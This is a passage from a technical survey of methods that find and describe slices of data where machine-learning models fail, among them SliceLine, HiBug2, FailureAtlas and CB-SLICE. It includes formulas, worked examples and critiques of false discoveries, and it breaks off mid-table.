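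Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets that were already labeled with which texts belong to each slice. They report F1, which combines the share of collected texts that belong in the slice with the share of the slice's texts that SemSlicer collected. A perfect slice scores 100%. The average F1 was 71.6% for the best fully automatic version, 75.9% when a person also helped write the question, and 63.0% with neither the eight examples nor a person's help.

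The automatic version's accuracy averaged 85% on short test sentences written about particular groups of people but only 57% on real online comments. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from gaps in the human labels. The researchers examined 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly collected by mistake and judged that 24 did belong, such as comments on Christianity that mention "scripture" without naming the religion.

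The models under test did significantly worse on seven of the 26 slices, and SemSlicer identified all seven despite its imperfect slices, with one false alarm. It was less reliable for measuring how serious a weakness was. On comments about gay people, the toxicity classifier's true accuracy was 10.7 points below its overall accuracy, but the gap on SemSlicer's version of the slice was only 5.7 points. Texts that don't belong in a slice can shrink the measured gap in this way.

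The results also show how strict a 20-point threshold is. Only one of the seven weaknesses had a gap that large, so Johnson and colleagues' rule would have rejected the other six. A toxicity classifier that is 10 points less accurate on comments about one group may still treat that group unfairly, so the threshold should depend on what the developer needs to know.

Sorting 6,000 comments took about 15 minutes and cost $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators. Language models have improved considerably since 2024, so a current version would probably be more accurate.

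A language model also has to interpret the description, and may read it differently than the developer does. Yang and colleagues gave SemSlicer to a researcher who was studying how well language models agree with different groups of people. The first slice, "gender", contained many texts that merely used words like "he" or "she". The researcher realised that the relevant texts were about power imbalance and changed the description. Looking through all the matches can therefore expose a vague description before anyone measures accuracy on the slice.

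All 26 descriptions in the main test were simple attributes, such as "Muslim" or "price", that the datasets already recorded. Yang and colleagues did not test SemSlicer on descriptions people wrote after looking at discovered groups, and those may be harder to apply. For images, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that lets users test their own descriptions much as GH-ESD tests machine-written ones.

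### Later studies with people

There appears to be no published study in which domain experts describe discovered groups and researchers then check the descriptions on all matching examples. The closest studies leave out one of these parts.

In the *VISLIX* study, six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and self-driving systems inspected detectors of cars, people, dogs and chairs. They spotted labelling mistakes, including cars that the detector had found but the annotators had missed. One of the tool's explanations for a group of errors was that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but it more likely failed because the towels and pillows hid part of the dog.

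One engineer suspected that snow caused errors and searched for "car in the snow weather", then adjusted how closely images had to match. The resulting slice had eight missed cars and five false alarms. The detector's recall was 27% on this slice, against 78% on all cars. Snow may well be a problem, but the slice contained only about 11 cars, and the engineer set the cutoff using a display that marked only the errors. Choosing a cutoff this way can fill the slice with errors selectively, which is the problem that testing is supposed to remove.

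In *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions* (2023), expert radiologists reviewed clusters of a fracture detector's mistakes. The rate of aberrant predictions ranged from below 1% in one cluster to 81% in another, so the clusters separated understandable mistakes from strange ones. The radiologists judged the mistakes but did not write descriptions for testing. Two other studies looked at interactive tools. *VLSlice* (2023) found that its users built more coherent slices than people with a simpler tool, and in *Divisi* (2025), 13 experienced data scientists valued finding variables they had not expected to matter. Neither result shows that people reached correct conclusions about a model's failures.

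Another way to judge descriptions is to teach them to the people who use a model. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) did this with a detector of traffic lights in blurred road photographs. Its method finds groups of images where people should rely on the detector more or less than they do, and a language model describes each group. The method then searches for counterexamples, which are images outside the group that fit the description and images inside it that do not. The language model revises the description to account for them. In one example, it changed "the highway during the night" to a clear and uncongested highway at night because the counterexamples included busy streets.

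People working with the detector's help were right 77.2% of the time without lessons and 82.6% of the time after lessons on the described groups, with 50 people in each condition. Lessons based on Domino's groups gave 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement. But those lessons left out the descriptions and showed only individual examples with feedback, so the comparison can't separate the quality of Domino's groups from the effect of describing them. On multiple-choice exam questions, where people worked with the language model GPT-3.5, the lessons made no difference.

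Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the exam result depended on the choice of measure, because someone may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question. They reused the questions and descriptions from that study and asked 20 people to judge only whether to use the model. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its failures. Practice may account for some of the gain, since everyone answered the same questions twice and the study had no group without lessons.

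The improvement was also uneven. On elementary mathematics, accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92%, but it fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had apparently applied descriptions to questions the descriptions did not clearly cover. A correct description can still mislead readers who can't tell which examples it includes. Johnson and colleagues asked participants to write descriptions that another person could quickly apply to a new image, but did not test whether other people could do so.

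## HiBug2: searching combinations of named attributes

Most of the methods so far find a group of failures first and then describe it, and the description often fits many inputs that the model handles well. Other methods start from a list of named attributes, such as the weather or the colour of an object, and record the value of each attribute for every input. Then they measure the model's accuracy on combinations of values, so every result already has a description, such as "white teddy bears that are sitting". PRIME's search over image tags works this way.

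### Slice Finder

Tables are the easiest data to search because their columns already name the attributes. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a program for searching tables. The paper's main example is a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A slice is a set of conditions on the columns, such as "sex = male and education = doctorate". Slice Finder divides numeric columns, such as age, into ranges.

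Slice Finder compares the average loss inside a slice with the average loss on the rest of the data. It requires a minimum effect size, which expresses the difference in units of the typical spread:

effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

It also requires the difference to be statistically significant, using Welch's t-test:

t = (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside / rows inside + variance outside / rows outside)

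Suppose the average loss is 0.5 inside a slice and 0.4 outside it, with a variance of 0.25 in both. The effect size is 0.2, which statisticians conventionally call small. With 100 rows inside the slice and 10,000 outside, t is about 2, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. With 1,000 rows inside, t is about 6 and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The effect size is the same in both cases, so a developer needs both the effect size and t.

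The search begins with slices with one condition. It reports those that pass both tests, adds a second condition to the others, and continues until it has as many slices as the user asked for. It never narrows a slice it has already reported, because the result would be a longer description of part of the same failure.

On the census data, the top five slices were married people, husbands, wives, and people with a capital gain of exactly 3,103 or exactly 4,386. Husbands and wives make up nearly all of the married people, so three of the five results describe much the same failure. A version of the program that splits the data with a decision tree also returned slices of five and seven people. Chung and colleagues assumed for this experiment that every slice was significant, but groups that small would probably have failed a significance test.

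### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder's stopping rule can hide the worst slices. Once it has reported "married people", for instance, it will not report married people with a doctorate, even if the model does far worse on them. SliceLine instead gives every slice a score and returns the highest:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all rows / rows in slice − 1)

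The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The user sets α, the weight on errors. The dataset as a whole always scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score above that. As an invented example, take 10,000 rows with an overall error rate of 10%:

| Slice | Rows | Error rate | Score with α = 0.95 | Score with α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 30% | 0.95 | 1.79 |
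| B | 100 | 60% | −0.20 | 3.96 |

With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, SliceLine returns A and rejects B. With α at 0.99, B scores much higher than A.

The number of possible slices grows so fast with the number of conditions that no program can check them all. Adding a condition can only remove rows, so neither the size of a slice nor its total number of errors can grow. The error rate can still rise or fall, but SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the best score that any narrower slice could reach. It also requires a minimum slice size, by default 1% of the rows or 32, whichever is larger, which in the same table means 100 rows. Suppose a slice in that table has 400 rows and 20 errors. Even if a narrower slice kept all 20 errors, its score with α at 0.95 could not exceed about −1.7, so the program skips all the narrower slices without checking them against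 the data. This makes the search exact, meaning it finds the true top scorers among all slices up to the chosen number of conditions.

On the census data, SliceLine never took more than 68 seconds. On a table of 192 million online advertising records, it searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. That table has about 76 million possible single conditions, but only 209 of them met the minimum size.

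### False discoveries

Searching many slices makes chance a serious problem. Suppose a program examines 1,000 groups of 50 images, and the model's true error rate is 10% on every group. Each group has about a 0.0245 probability of containing ten or more errors, so about 25 groups will show an error rate of 20% or more even though none is an error slice. In a search over named attributes, each of these groups also has a clear description.

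The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. With an accepted probability of 5% and 1,000 groups, chance must produce a group's result less than 0.005% of the time for the group to pass. This requires at least 16 errors in 50 images, an error rate of 32%. False slices become very unlikely, but the search misses most real ones, because a group with a true error rate of 20% would reach 16 errors only about 3% of the time.

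The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's because it only limits the expected share of false results among those it reports. It ranks the groups by p-value, from smallest to largest, and sets the limit for the group in place *k* at *k* times Bonferroni's limit. It then reports every group up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, which treats the accepted probability of a false alarm as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery adds to it. Unlike the other two corrections, alpha-investing doesn't require the number of tests in advance, which suits a user who keeps asking for more slices. Slice Finder tests the simplest and largest slices first and uses the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real error slices appear early. On the census data, alpha-investing was slightly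 more accurate than the other two corrections. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a system that spreads the search over many machines, also tests each slice for significance.

SliceLine has no formal correction for false discoveries. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that these are unlikely because the program returns only a few slices, each slice must have a minimum size, and a person inspects the results. This is reasonable for large tables. The minimum on the census data is 326 rows, and a slice of that size with a true error rate of 10% would rarely show a rate above 15% by chance. The argument is weaker for small tables, where a slice may have only 32 rows.

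A developer can also test the reported slices on new data, as JANUS does. If the developer tested each of the 25 false groups in the example on 50 new images, on average fewer than one group would again have an error rate of 20%.

### From tables to photographs

Photographs don't come with a table of attributes, so someone has to create one. Chen, Li and Xu (2023), in *HiBug*, used ChatGPT to suggest attributes for a task and vision-language models, which process images and text together, to tag the images with them. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) improved the method in *HiBug2*, which also circulated as DebugAgent. They found HiBug's tags inconsistent. For a model that locates a person's joints, the possible tags for "age" included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices. HiBug also concentrated on the main object and neglected the background and image quality.

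HiBug2 uses GPT-4 models and prepares the data in three steps:

1. It generates attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It shows the language model pairs of photographs and asks how they differ, which can bring out peculiarities of the dataset. It also asks what makes the task difficult, such as features that could make one kind of bear look like another.
2. It lists the possible tags for each attribute, with "yes" and "no" wherever a question allows it. It then looks at some of the photographs and adds any tags that are missing.
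3. It gives every photograph one tag for each attribute. "Not visible" is available for things that may not be in the picture.

The list for the joint-locating model includes whether the person is lying down, the colour of their clothes, whether the background is similar in colour to the person, and the camera angle. Tagging takes more than 95% of the running time, about half an hour for 10,000 photographs with 50 queries running in parallel, but a developer can reuse the tags when testing later models on the same photographs.

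### Thousands of error slices

With 60 attributes of three tags each, there are 34,220 ways to choose three attributes and 27 tag combinations for each choice, or about 924,000 slices. Like SliceLine, HiBug2 adds one condition at a time and skips all subsets of a slice that already has too few images, but its minimum is only ten. It builds each new candidate from two surviving slices that differ in a single attribute. This search was about 115 times faster than checking every combination of three attributes separately, and about 510 times faster for combinations of four.

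The threshold for an error slice was a shortfall of more than 0.2 from the model's overall performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues searched combinations of three attributes for eleven models:

| Task | Error slices per model | Overlap between models' worst 10% of slices |
|---|---|---|
| Telling five kinds of bear apart, including teddy bears | 384 to 1,086 | 31% |
| Locating a person's joints | 2,053 to 11,357 | 73% |
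| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 2,014 to 4,808 | 86% |

HiBug2 found that ResNet-18 confused white teddy bears with polar bears when the teddy bears were not holding anything. BLIP, a model trained on images and text, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

The slice totals are less informative. The search for ResNet-18's weaknesses used 4,250 photographs, 850 of each of five kinds of bear. The network's reported accuracy on them was 71.2%, which implies about 1,200 errors, only slightly more than the 1,086 error slices. Most of the slices must therefore overlap heavily, and Chen and colleagues note that error slices are not separate faults.

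Some of the error slices are probably also due to chance, because HiBug2 does not correct for multiple testing. At an overall accuracy of 71.2%, a slice of ten images on which the network does no worse than usual still has about a 13% chance of qualifying as an error slice. For a slice of 50 images, the chance is about 0.1%.

HiBug2 removes slices on which the model does better than on the broader slices that contain them. This is meant to get rid of irrelevant tags. But when an irrelevant yes/no tag divides a slice in two, accuracy will nearly always be lower in one part than in the whole slice, because the accuracy of the whole is an average of the two. The lower-accuracy part can therefore survive with the irrelevant tag in its description.

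The overlap between models doesn't rule out chance, because all the models for a task ran on the same images. If a slice happened to contain several unusually difficult photographs, it would probably rank low for every model. To explain the difference between tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest that detectors share weaknesses because some scenes are inherently hard, while classifiers' failures depend more on their training data.

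### Predicting failures outside the dataset

A small set of test images may contain no examples of a combination on which the model fails. HiBug2 predicts such slices in two ways. It can take a known error slice and replace one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute, according to CLIP. For example, it might turn white sitting teddy bears into cream-coloured ones. It can also ask GPT to propose combinations that should be difficult, without telling it anything about the model's errors. The researchers then measured performance on the predicted slices, compared with the model's overall performance:

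| Source of predictions | Bears | Joints | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tag | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

These slices are better evidence than the thousands from the search because HiBug2 chose them before anyone measured the model on them, so the averages do not come from picking the worst results. When a tag is replaced, the new slice also shares no images with the old one, since each image has only one tag per attribute. On bears, however, replacing a tag lowered performance only slightly, so many of those 100 predictions were probably not error slices. Rare combinations may also be harder in general, and testing randomly chosen ones would show how much of the decline the predictions explain.

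### Repair

To repair a model, HiBug2 tags a pool of additional images and adds those in the worst slices to the training data. Chen and colleagues compared this with HiBug and with adding random images from the same pool. All the measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Added training images | Bears | Joints | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
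| Chosen by HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| Chosen by HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

The result is clearest for the detector, because random images hardly helped it. On bears, adding random images gave more than 60% of the improvement that HiBug2 did. The bear test set had only 250 photographs, so HiBug2's lead over HiBug was fewer than two photographs. The experiment had no control that added images the model got wrong, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the descriptions and how much on training with harder images.

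In a smaller experiment, the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 20 new photographs of white sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. It rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that shared neither. A developer who repairs one slice therefore needs to retest the others.

### Wrong tags and missing attributes

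The accuracy of each description depends on the tags. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags will not change a slice's average performance much. This is true of large slices with scattered mistakes, but the average for a slice of ten images can change considerably if two or three don't belong. Wrong tags distort the results more when the tagging model struggles with the same images as the model under test.

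Suppose a classifier gets 10% of dog photographs wrong, including 10 of the 100 that show a dog on a leash. The tagging model also wrongly marks 20 blurred photographs as showing a leash, and the classifier gets 18 of those wrong. The measured error rate for "dogs on a leash" is then 28 out of 120, or 23%. A developer would conclude that the classifier struggles with leashes, when the real problem is blur. New photographs would not expose the mistake if the same tagging model selected them.

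The search also cannot find a failure that no listed attribute captures. HiBug2's tags can record that a bicycle is partly hidden, but not that a person is hiding it. No simple tag covers "a dumpster that looks like a truck" either. Both are error slices in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, on which HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices. A language model judged that 36% of these were relevant to a true slice and that together they matched 71% of the true slices. For the 102 descriptions from GH-ESD, the figures were 74% and 90%. A developer using HiBug2 would therefore read about 36 times as many descriptions and still miss more of the known failures.

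### GH-ESD: checking whole sentences

GH-ESD, which first appeared in December 2025 as SliceLens, also writes descriptions before measuring errors, but it uses full sentences instead of tags and applies them to single objects. A street photograph may contain ten cars a detector found and one it missed, and a label for the whole image would not distinguish the missed car from the others. For the description "faces partially hidden by objects", precision-at-10 was 0.80 when GH-ESD examined each face and 0.60 when it examined whole images.

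A vision-language model looks at the marked region and answers whether it fits the description. GH-ESD takes the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and calculates a score:

score = probability of "yes" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It first discards objects with scores of 0.5 or below, since many of these don't fit the description at all. It then sorts the rest by score, moves a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than two percentage points when the score rises by 0.1.

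Using the steepest line brings back the problem of multiple tests, because a window may contain as few as five objects, and one of many short windows can easily show a steep rise by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error, with a less than 5% probability of arising by chance. Measured against the experts' list, this version had an F1 of 0.78, and the original had 0.77. The result remained stable when they added the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests, so a developer has little reason to leave it out.

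On the same benchmark, the researchers reran the earlier methods with newer language models:

| Method | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| HiBug, adapted to single objects | 0.31 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 |
| GH-ESD | 0.73 |

HiBug2 scored 0.63 whether it used GPT-5.2 or the same Gemini model as GH-ESD, so a stronger language model does not explain the difference. When only the five most typical members of each slice counted, the two methods scored almost the same with the same Gemini model, 0.77 and 0.78. HiBug2 can therefore pick out a few clear examples of most failures but is less accurate on the rest of each slice. The benchmark may favour GH-ESD, because the experts also defined the benchmark's slices in sentences.

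### FailureAtlas: making the test inputs

A search of existing photographs can cover only the combinations that someone has photographed. Image generators are easier to test in this respect because a tester can write a text prompt for any combination. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such prompts from a list of 758 objects and 437 attributes, compiled by a language model and expanded with terms from two existing datasets.

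FailureAtlas begins with prompts for single objects, such as "dog", then adds one attribute and then a second. The list allows about 7.4 million such prompts. The generator makes 25 images for each prompt tested, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what each image shows. A prompt counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match it.

FailureAtlas does not test longer versions of a prompt that has failed. If the generator can't draw a dog, the system skips "jumping dog". This saves much work and keeps the descriptions short, but it assumes that extra attributes never make a prompt easier. The researchers acknowledge exceptions, such as "a red strawberry", which may be easier than "a strawberry" because it is less ambiguous. FailureAtlas also trains a small model to predict which prompts will fail and tests those first, which roughly doubled how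 fast it found failures.

The researchers applied it to two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5, share that failed | SDXL Turbo, share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 21.3% of 758 | 12.0% of 758 |
| With one attribute | 84.1% of 134,816 | 72.0% of 150,170 |
| With two attributes | 44.0% of 303,893 | 37.3% of 889,487 |

FailureAtlas found 247,430 error slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo has more error slices, even though it is the stronger generator, because more of its short prompts passed, which left more long ones to test. The failure rate falls when the search adds a second attribute because it has already dropped the combinations that failed with one attribute.

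The generator misses the 80% mark on 84% of the prompts with one attribute, so missing it is normal and these are not error slices in the usual sense. The individual examples are more useful to a developer than the totals. SDXL Turbo often failed to draw a recognisable screwdriver, and it drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter.

Errors by the automatic grader also affect the counts. Its results matched people's judgments on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. Suppose a generator drew an attribute perfectly every time and the grader wrongly rejected 15% of the images. A prompt judged on that attribute alone would still fail about 16% of the time. In practice, some of the grader's errors are wrong acceptances, so 16% is an upper estimate for an average attribute. But the grader may be much worse on some attributes and report failures on nearly every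 prompt that contains them.

Even with a perfect grader, 25 images give only a rough estimate of a prompt's success rate. The researchers found that generating more images changed the success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points on average, but for a single prompt with a true rate of 80%, the measured rate is typically off by about eight points. A developer could easily retest any suspicious prompt with more images. Retesting every prompt would take a lot of computation, since the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone required about 11 million images.

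The researchers also looked for a cause in a sample of one million captioned images from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data. Objects and attributes that the generator handled badly were rarer on average, which suggests that more examples might help. But the generator also failed on some relatively common objects, including "badminton" and "sensor", so a shortage of examples does not explain every failure.

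## CB-SLICE: audits based on the concepts a model uses

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) audits networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. When such a network gives a wrong answer, an auditor can change one concept at a time and see which changes affect the label. HiBug2's tags record what a picture shows, but they come from a separate model, so a developer can't tell from them whether the classifier's answer depended on any of it.

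### Two test sets with known biases

Much of the research on this problem uses two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training pictures, most waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and most landbirds in a forest, so a network can do well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a classifier of blond and dark hair on 162,770 of the celebrity portraits in CelebA, which earlier sections introduced. Of these portraits, 1,387 show blond men.

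With ordinary training, the networks correctly classified 97.3% of Waterbirds pictures and 94.8% of CelebA pictures on average, but only 60.0% and 41.1% in the worst group of each dataset. They correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures in every group, so the weakness shows up only on held-out pictures. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the official Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. This gives the rare combinations enough pictures for a reliable measurement.

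The known answers are not perfect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. Correcting the labels raised one training method's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, so wrong labels had caused some of the apparent failures. The paper also tested whether "blond men" is a uniform group by training on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. The same training method's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard test. A method that returns "blond men" is scored as fully correct on CelebA even if the model's real weakness is narrower.

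### Bias-to-Text: keywords from captions

Domino needs a list of candidate phrases, which limits what it can report. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take the words from captions instead. Their method, Bias-to-Text, runs a captioning model on the pictures of one class that the classifier got wrong and extracts the most characteristic words. It then uses CLIP to score each word:

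score = average similarity to the misclassified pictures − average similarity to the correctly classified ones

The subtraction removes words that fit the whole class. These are some of the results for blond people and for landbirds:

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on matching pictures | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond | face | 0.06 | 88.5% | 86.0% |
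| Landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% | 89.9% |
| Landbird | lake | 1.17 | 80.0% | 89.9% |
| Landbird | species in flight | −0.92 | 44.4% | 89.9% |

"Man" is the known answer for blond hair, and accuracy on all the matching pictures, including those the classifier got right, confirms it. The score is less reliable than the accuracy. Filtering by the score would discard "species in flight", on which the classifier did as badly as on "ocean". Some of these groups may be tiny, since an accuracy of 44.4% could come from four correct answers out of nine.

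Kim and colleagues used the keyword "man" and CLIP to sort the training portraits into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training and 90.0% for the same retraining with human annotations. On chest X-rays, however, the captioning model produced nonsense such as "broken nose", and they conclude that such images need a specialised one.

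### Failure directions

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues train a linear classifier for each class instead of sorting pictures into groups. The classifier uses CLIP embeddings to separate the pictures that the audited model got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to its flat boundary, which they call a failure direction, points from easy pictures towards hard ones. How well the classifier predicts errors on held-out pictures indicates whether the errors follow a consistent pattern.

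To describe the failure direction in words, the method subtracts the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The best description is the specific caption for which this difference points most nearly along the failure direction. Domino's subtraction compares a group with its class, whereas a failure direction compares errors with successes, so attributes common to errors and successes have little effect on it.

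In one test, the model had to tell young faces from old ones after training mostly on young women and old men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the pictures that the linear classifier flagged as likely errors. In another test, Jain and colleagues made one kind of picture rare within each of 20 broad classes. The caption describing the rare kind ranked first for 80% of the classes. Each class had only five candidate captions, one for each kind of picture, so guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time.

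On chest X-rays, Jain and colleagues examined patients without fluid around the lungs. X-rays taken from the front, which are common for patients too ill to stand, made up 38% of these images, 55% of the errors and 60% of the flagged images. The direction therefore picked up a real pattern, but many of the flagged images were not taken from the front. The method also gives each class only one direction, so if a classifier fails on two unrelated kinds of picture, the direction captures mainly the more prominent one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

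### Describing the pictures or explaining the errors

Konforti and colleagues object that an outside model describes what the misclassified pictures look like, which may not be why the classifier failed. Suppose a classifier mistakes 30 landbirds for waterbirds, and all 30 stand by a lake. "Lake" accurately describes these pictures, but the classifier may have failed because the birds were large or had an unusual bill. The outside model can also add its own biases to the description.

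The descriptions are still useful despite this objection, because anyone can test a claim about accuracy, such as "The classifier does badly on landbirds by lakes", on new pictures without knowing the cause. The cause does matter for repairs. If size is the problem, adding small landbirds by lakes to the training set may change little.

Earlier researchers looked for causes inside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in a network's internal features. To find the direction for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the network's features for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and moving a picture's features along it should act like adding stripes.

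*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) uses these vectors to find which concept changes would have corrected an error. In one example, a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, and adding "stripes" to its features corrects the prediction. The method searches 168 concepts for a small set of changes that makes the correct label more likely. It can't add a concept that is already in the image, or more of a concept than real images contain.

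The researchers tested this on 20 extreme planted biases, in which every training picture of the affected class contained the planted concept. In one, every dog appeared with snow, so the network failed on dogs without snow. The planted concept was among the top three suggestions for 95% of the errors, compared with 2% for random choices. When the right concept was missing from the list, the method suggested related ones.

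In a medical test, the researchers gave side-view chest X-rays to a network trained only on frontal ones. They selected 150 that it got wrong, and CB-SLICE identified "side view" as the main cause of every error. This is plausible given the training data, but the test included no side views that the network got right. In a second case, CB-SLICE ranked "dark skin" among the top three causes for 23 of 24 misclassified pictures of allergic skin reactions on dark skin. The training set contained 24 pictures of such reactions on dark skin, compared with 259 for the lightest skin tones. But the classifier, which had to choose among 114 skin conditions, was right on only about 20% of all pictures, so the 24 errors alone don't establish that it did worse on dark skin than on other skin.

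Concept activation vectors also have technical weaknesses. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a concept's vectors can be inconsistent between layers of a network, overlap with those of other concepts, and depend on where in the picture the concept appears. If the vector for "snow" overlaps with the one for "mountain", a correction that seems to involve snow may really involve mountains.

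### How CB-SLICE works

The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts whether each concept on a fixed list is present, and the second part computes the label from these predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes how a person can intervene by changing a predicted concept and letting the network recompute the label. Training the model requires pictures with a label for every concept. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 features of the birds, such as size and bill colour, and four backgrounds as concepts.

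CB-SLICE starts with the validation pictures that the network misclassified. First, it looks for the concepts that drive the errors, using a score from *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023):

score = (1 − *c*) × *D*(absent) + *c* × *D*(present)

Here *c* is the probability that the network gives to the concept. *D*(absent) measures how far the label probabilities move when CB-SLICE sets the concept to absent, and *D*(present) measures how far they move when it sets the concept to present. Each is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all labels of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

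In an invented example, the network gives a probability of 80% to "waterbird" for a landbird by a lake. If CB-SLICE sets "medium size" to absent, the probability falls to 30%, so

*D*(absent) = 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.583

In the paper's experiments, the second part of the network receives each concept only as present or absent. It already treats "medium size" as present, so setting it to present changes nothing and *D*(present) is 0. The table gives the scores for this concept and two others that the network also predicts to be present:

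| Concept | Predicted probability | "Waterbird" after removing the concept | *D*(absent) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium size | 0.90 | 30% | 0.583 | 0.058 |
| black bill | 0.60 | 70% | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| lake | 0.99 | 30% | 0.583 | 0.006 |

Removing the lake changes the prediction as much as removing "medium size", but the lake's score is only a tenth as high because the network detects it with more confidence. The score is highest for concepts that strongly affect the prediction and that the network may have detected wrongly, so it can understate the role of a background that is detected correctly but still leads to the wrong label. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

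Second, it clusters the errors by the network's predictions for these concepts. It uses a mixture model, as Domino does, and adds two terms that favour groups whose members share both true and predicted concepts. A group might contain small birds that the network predicted to be medium-sized. In the experiments, CB-SLICE formed between 7 and 16 groups. It ranks groups by how often the network gave their members the same wrong label and by how similar the members' concept predictions are, and it penalises very small groups.

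Third, it names each group. It again changes one concept at a time, but now measures how much this shifts the probability of belonging to the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted.

These marks can help a developer choose a repair. If the network predicted the keywords incorrectly, it needs to recognise those concepts better. If it predicted them all correctly, the fault is in the step from concepts to label, usually because the combination was rare in training. One group of the second kind contained blond men without a big nose. About 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with about 22% of the women.

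The third step explains why a picture belongs to one group of errors rather than another, which is a different question from why the network got it wrong. The first step keeps only concepts that affect the label on average, but a keyword may still have little effect on the label within its own group. Konforti and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would correct the keywords and count how many errors disappear.

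### Results on four datasets

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the paper uses MetaShift and MNIST-Sum. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the network adds two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. The researchers planted two error slices. They made the pair (2,2) rare, and coloured 90% of the (1,1) pairs red, so the network fails on (1,1) pairs that are not red. In the paper's version of CelebA, the network predicts a person's sex, and hair colour is one of the concepts.

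This is the precision-at-10 of each method on networks that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
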